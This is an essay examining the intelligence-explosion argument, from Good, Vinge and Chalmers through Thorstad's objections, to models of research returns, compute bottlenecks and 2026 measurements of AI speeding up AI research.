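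The argument shows that each machine could be better than the last, but not by how much. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, the machines would keep improving forever but never get far beyond the first.

The process doesn't have to start with a computer. Vinge thought linking people closely to computers was probably a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than building it from scratch, because people already have the parts that are hardest to develop. He said in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. Chalmers agrees that improved brains could begin an explosion, but expects them to be at best its first stage, because living tissue is slow and the brain's structure may limit what anyone can add to it.

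Vinge also warned against confusing a faster mind with a better one. A dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of experience without having a single human insight. He called superintelligence that was only faster "weak" superhumanity, and thought the strong kind would be profoundly different.

Chalmers turned the argument into three premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which one was wrong:

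1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. He also added to every premise that a "defeater" might stop the process, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next machine. He thought such decisions were the most likely defeaters. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government wouldn't prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it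 first.

The second premise depends on how people build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent results. Copying a brain into a computer isn't clearly extendible, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning procedure or train for longer. He has been right about this so far, as developers have pushed the same family of methods past most people's level in mathematics and programming without meeting a barrier.

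The third premise is Good's loop, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his 2012 reply to critics, he describes a parody that a teacher offered at one of his talks, in which a superteacher teaches even better teachers and so starts a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, probably because a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and because pupils' brains limit how much they can learn. The limit on pupils needn't apply to machines, since designers can give them more memory or a new structure. It is much less clear whether each generation of machines would pass on its whole advantage.

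Readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing can still accept a version of the argument. Chalmers replaces intelligence with an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and other abilities that we care about, such as doing science. The explosion then matters only to the extent that these other abilities rise with programming.

None of these premises is about the history of the universe. Sandberg concludes that historical data on accelerating change can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion. Good's argument would be just as strong if evolution and technology had advanced at a slow, steady rate for four billion years. Even Vinge needed a trend only to estimate when the Singularity would occur. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), he presented the Singularity as one of several scenarios, in which exponential growth in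 hardware continues "at least long enough to create our post-human successors".

### Evolution as an existence proof

Evolution still plays a smaller role in the argument. Vinge's best analogy for the Singularity was the rise of humankind. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because they have to try things out in the world. People can ask "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to run such simulations even faster, and thought the change would be as great as the one that separates us from other animals. The comparison uses a single event, so it would work equally well if humans were a fluke. It illustrates how much a new way of solving problems can change, but gives no reason to expect another.

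Chalmers uses evolution to support his first premise. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much sooner. Moravec had made the same point using flight as an example. Long before people built aeroplanes, birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that an observation selection effect leaves a gap in this reasoning. We would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved even if that happened on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Intelligence may therefore have evolved here through extreme luck, which engineers couldn't count on.

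How much this weakens Chalmers's argument depends on how observers should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour theories on which more observers exist. Many more would exist if intelligence evolved easily, so our existence alone supports Chalmers. Some philosophers are suspicious of drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under the main alternatives, we have to examine the details of evolution, such as how often clever animals appeared. Shulman and Bostrom think these details rule out many ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but not all of them.

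In slides on the same subject, Shulman points out that the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants evolved fairly easily from an ancestor something like a flatworm. Human intelligence may then be easy to evolve as well, or the step from a chimpanzee's intelligence to ours may be hard. Or that early ancestor may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. In that case, the octopus and the crow wouldn't be independent successes, because both inherited that nervous system.

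Chalmers accepted enough of this to give the evolutionary argument "a secondary role". He relied instead on the claim that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it.

Engineers might also try to repeat evolution inside a computer. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in all the world's animals at about 10^25, of which insects account for about a tenth. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would therefore need:

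10^25 neurons × 1,000 operations a second × 1 billion = 10^37 operations a second

Shulman and Bostrom's estimate ranges from 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest computer of 2012 reached 10^16. At the rate of progress they assumed, a century would raise that by about 15 powers of ten, only enough to reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, since most natural selection has nothing to do with intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation needed by five powers of ten or 25.

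AI developers have since built their systems without simulating either a brain or the history of life. A training run of 10^26 operations is far smaller than the 3 × 10^44 that a computer running at 10^37 operations per second would perform in a year. This doesn't quite show that engineers can produce intelligence with less computation than evolution did, because they train their models on human writing, which evolved brains produced. But the resulting systems are much better evidence for Chalmers's first premise than octopuses are, because they show directly that people can build machines that reason, however unlikely intelligence was to evolve.

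### Kurzweil's curve and Good's loop

Kurzweil also expects machines to improve themselves, but he sees this as continuing a curve that began soon after the Big Bang. Good argues that something new begins when a machine becomes a better designer than people, and his argument doesn't depend on the shape of the earlier curve.

The difference came up in a discussion between Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg describes. Moravec had explored models in which computers alone drive the growth of knowledge, and in these models knowledge became infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil objected that he could hardly justify a growth rate proportional to any power of knowledge greater than 1. He preferred a rate proportional to knowledge multiplied by its logarithm. For example, when the number of people using a network doubles, the network becomes only slightly more valuable to each of them. Under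 this rule, knowledge grows double-exponentially but stays finite at any given date.

Kurzweil got this result partly because his equations include weaker feedback than his narrative describes. They assume that spending on computers grows independently of what people discover. Sandberg points out that if new knowledge also made society richer and so increased that spending, Kurzweil's equations would reach infinity at a finite date too.

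### When the feedback runs away

The simplest explosion involves speed alone. Suppose that machines design computer chips and also run on them, and that doubling a chip's speed always takes 18 months of work at the original speed. After one doubling the designers think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, and the one after that 4.5:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

Infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, here three years, as in hyperbolic growth. Physical limits would stop the process long before then, but Chalmers thinks it might first push speed and intelligence to those limits.

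The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a more realistic version in 1985, which Sandberg reviews. Solomonoff imagined a fixed number of human computer scientists and a growing number of machines that could do the same work. Society buys more machines each year, and the price of computing falls faster as the combined community of humans and machines grows. If the first year's spending buys as much research capacity as all the humans provide, the model reaches infinity in between four and five years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes a little over 21 years. The delay is only about 17 years because most of the growth comes from the feedback between research and cheaper computing.

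In both models, improvements don't get harder to find. Suppose instead that each doubling takes k times as much research as the one before. The machines still work twice as fast after every doubling, so each doubling takes k/2 times as long as the last.

| Months needed for | Same research each time (k = 1) | Half as much again (k = 1.5) | Twice as much (k = 2) | Three times as much (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
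| First doubling | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Second | 9 | 13.5 | 18 | 27 |
| Third | 4.5 | 10.1 | 18 | 40.5 |
| Tenth | About a day | 1.4 | 18 | 692 |
| All doublings | 36 | 72 | Never finishes | Never finishes |

With k at 1.5, research gets harder but the explosion still happens, in six years instead of three. With k at 3, growth slows, and the tenth doubling takes almost 58 years even though the machines doing the research are by then 512 times as fast as the first ones. With k at exactly 2, the added difficulty cancels the added speed, and growth is an ordinary exponential.

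Economists often express this as r, the number of times a technology doubles when the total research done on it doubles. An explosion requires r above 1. In the table, r is about 1.7 when k is 1.5, and about 0.6 when k is 3.

Chalmers had himself considered a case in which the gains shrink, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Those machines would never get more than about 21 per cent beyond their starting point. With a steady gain of 10 per cent, they would be a hundred times better after 49 generations. He expected the gains to hold steady or even grow, and gave Alan Turing as an example. The difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, he thought, but it was the difference between "a computer and nothing of importance".

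### Thorstad's objections

Chalmers wrote in 2012 that he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis. The philosopher David Thorstad took it up in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines could come close to human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect the long period of accelerating growth that would take them orders of magnitude further.

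He quickly dismisses the Turing example. It is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the gains would continue through many generations. The example also depends on equating intelligence with the ability to design. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design a computer.

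Thorstad also thinks the claim that an explosion will happen needs extraordinary evidence, because an explosion is so unlike ordinary growth. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. It is right to be sceptical of that as a forecast. But a much smaller explosion, with ten years of progress in one year and then a stop, would still transform the world, and the claim that it will happen needs less evidence. Thorstad himself says that his point about research getting harder may not be a severe threat to progress "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge.

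Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people soon catch the easy fish and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is looking for them.

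This is true, but the table shows that to prevent an explosion, research has to get harder faster than the researchers multiply. Thorstad's main example from computing is the eighteenfold rise that Bloom and colleagues found in the research needed to double the density of chips. That rise was spread over about 21 doublings, so each took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before, a k of 1.14. If the research effort had doubled each time chip density did, the sum in the table would have come to 42 months instead of 36. But people did the research, and their number didn't double with each doubling of chip density, so no explosion happened.

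Thorstad uses the same finding against Bostrom, with less success. Bostrom calculates how fast a machine's intelligence grows by dividing the effort spent on improving it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. He assumes that recalcitrance falls as fast as intelligence rises, and cites Moore's law in support. Thorstad replies that the recalcitrance of chips has been increasing. The effort per doubling has increased, but later doublings add far more transistors than earlier ones. Measured per transistor, as Bostrom's definition requires, the effort fell by a factor of more than 160,000, which is close to what Bostrom assumed.

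A stronger objection is that intelligence may not grow as fast as transistor counts. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power led to only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. If each doubling of computing power added only a fixed amount to a machine's research ability, the percentage gain would keep shrinking, and any explosion would die out.

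However, whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used in chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that steadily gains 400 points at a time therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about ten each time. Chalmers had noticed that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. So the measure that matters is how much faster research goes when machines of a given ability do it, and measuring that requires data on research.

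Thorstad's remaining objections concern material limits. Machines can't shrink transistors below the size of atoms, and they need energy and very expensive factories. Chalmers accepts that such limits exist but sees little reason to think that human minds are close to them, since it would be a coincidence if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum. Physical limits could therefore end an explosion, but intelligence may be able to grow a great deal first.

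Bottlenecks are a more immediate worry. If engineers speed up nine tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. A tenfold speedup in research would be astonishing, but research could get no faster than that while the remaining tenth stayed the same.

### Returns to AI research and the limits of computing

In AI research, the most likely bottleneck is the computing power needed for experiments. Even a million artificial researchers would have to share their company's chips to test their ideas. In Tadepalli's model, where progress depends on both labour and research computing, ten times as much labour with the same chips makes progress only 3.5 times as fast, and doubling the labour makes it 1.46 times as fast. For an explosion without extra chips, each doubling would then have to take less than 1.46 times as much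 research as the last, instead of less than 2 times as in the table, so the case with k at 1.5 would narrowly miss the threshold.

That model lets labour replace computing to some extent, however scarce chips become. Whitfill and Wu tested this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers and computing power substituted for each other easily, so abundant artificial researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In a second model, which took into account that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, computing and labour complemented each other, so a fixed stock of chips would hold back progress however many researchers there were. The data from these four companies were too limited to show which model was right.

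In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate the whole process, assuming that AI has fully automated AI research and that the supply of chips stays fixed. Their central estimate for r was about 1.2, just above the threshold, within a range of about 0.4 to 3.6. Both the exploding and the fading case in the table are well inside that range. They also let r fall as software approaches its limits, so every explosion they model eventually ends. They thought an explosion would probably fit more than three years of progress into one year, but probably not more than ten.

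These estimates have moved the dispute a long way from Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They also give defenders an answer to Thorstad's charge that they assume rapid growth, since they now measure the returns and admit that an explosion may not happen. But the measurements come from a period when people did nearly all the research, and nobody knows whether the same returns would hold for machines.

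### AI research in 2026

In 1993 Vinge imagined what people would see if no Singularity were coming. In that case, he thought, improvements in hardware would level off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the increasingly complicated work of design. There would be some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". Instead, AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and the question is how much this speeds up their research.

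METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. Its first estimate, in March 2025, was about seven months. This halving resembles the start of the series 18, 9, 4.5, but AI companies also bought far more chips in those twenty months, and rapidly growing investment could shorten the doubling time even if AI systems did none of the research. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and a model that can work alone for longer doesn't necessarily have better ideas.

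OpenAI measured its own research more directly. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. This unevenness is what a bottleneck would look like. If research consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents finished 46 per cent of them instantly while people did the rest at the usual pace, research would still go less than twice as fast, because the remaining tasks would take up nearly all of the time.

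The same measurements show that artificial researchers cost money to run. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. The agents run on the same kind of chips as the experiments, so a company short of chips has to choose between running more agents and running more experiments.

Better judgement could ease that shortage. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 choose the experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran them, and compared the results with those of 24 human experts. The model used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the advantage carried over to a whole laboratory, it would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments, which in Tadepalli's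 model would speed up progress by about 45 per cent. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that computing must be a hard limit. But eight tasks with clear goals are a small part of research, and better judgement can save only the computing that people would have wasted.

Forecasters draw very different conclusions from such evidence. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

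The researcher Ege Erdil is much more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is still high for a sceptic, since 2029 was only about two years away. His median date for full automation was 2040. He had argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that ideas are of limited use without more computing and data, so a large supply of artificial researchers wouldn't be enough.

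The AI Futures Project has the better evidence that research is getting faster. Erdil doubts that this speedup will keep feeding itself, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up research today isn't enough to settle that. Suppose AI makes a company's research three times as fast, so that its models double in ability every four months instead of every 12. If research then gets harder as fast as the new models speed it up, the doubling time stays at four months, and the company gets a large gain only once. In an explosion, the doubling time would keep shrinking, to three months, then to a little over two, even if the company bought no more chips and hired nobody.

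So far no company has held its computing and its staff constant for long enough to find out. Researchers could partly correct for this by publishing how much computing and human labour went into each improvement, and how much of the work AI did. Even then, a few doublings wouldn't be enough to tell, because in the table the explosion with k at 1.5 and the plain exponential differ by only a quarter at the second doubling, and METR's uncertainty about the best models has been far larger than that.
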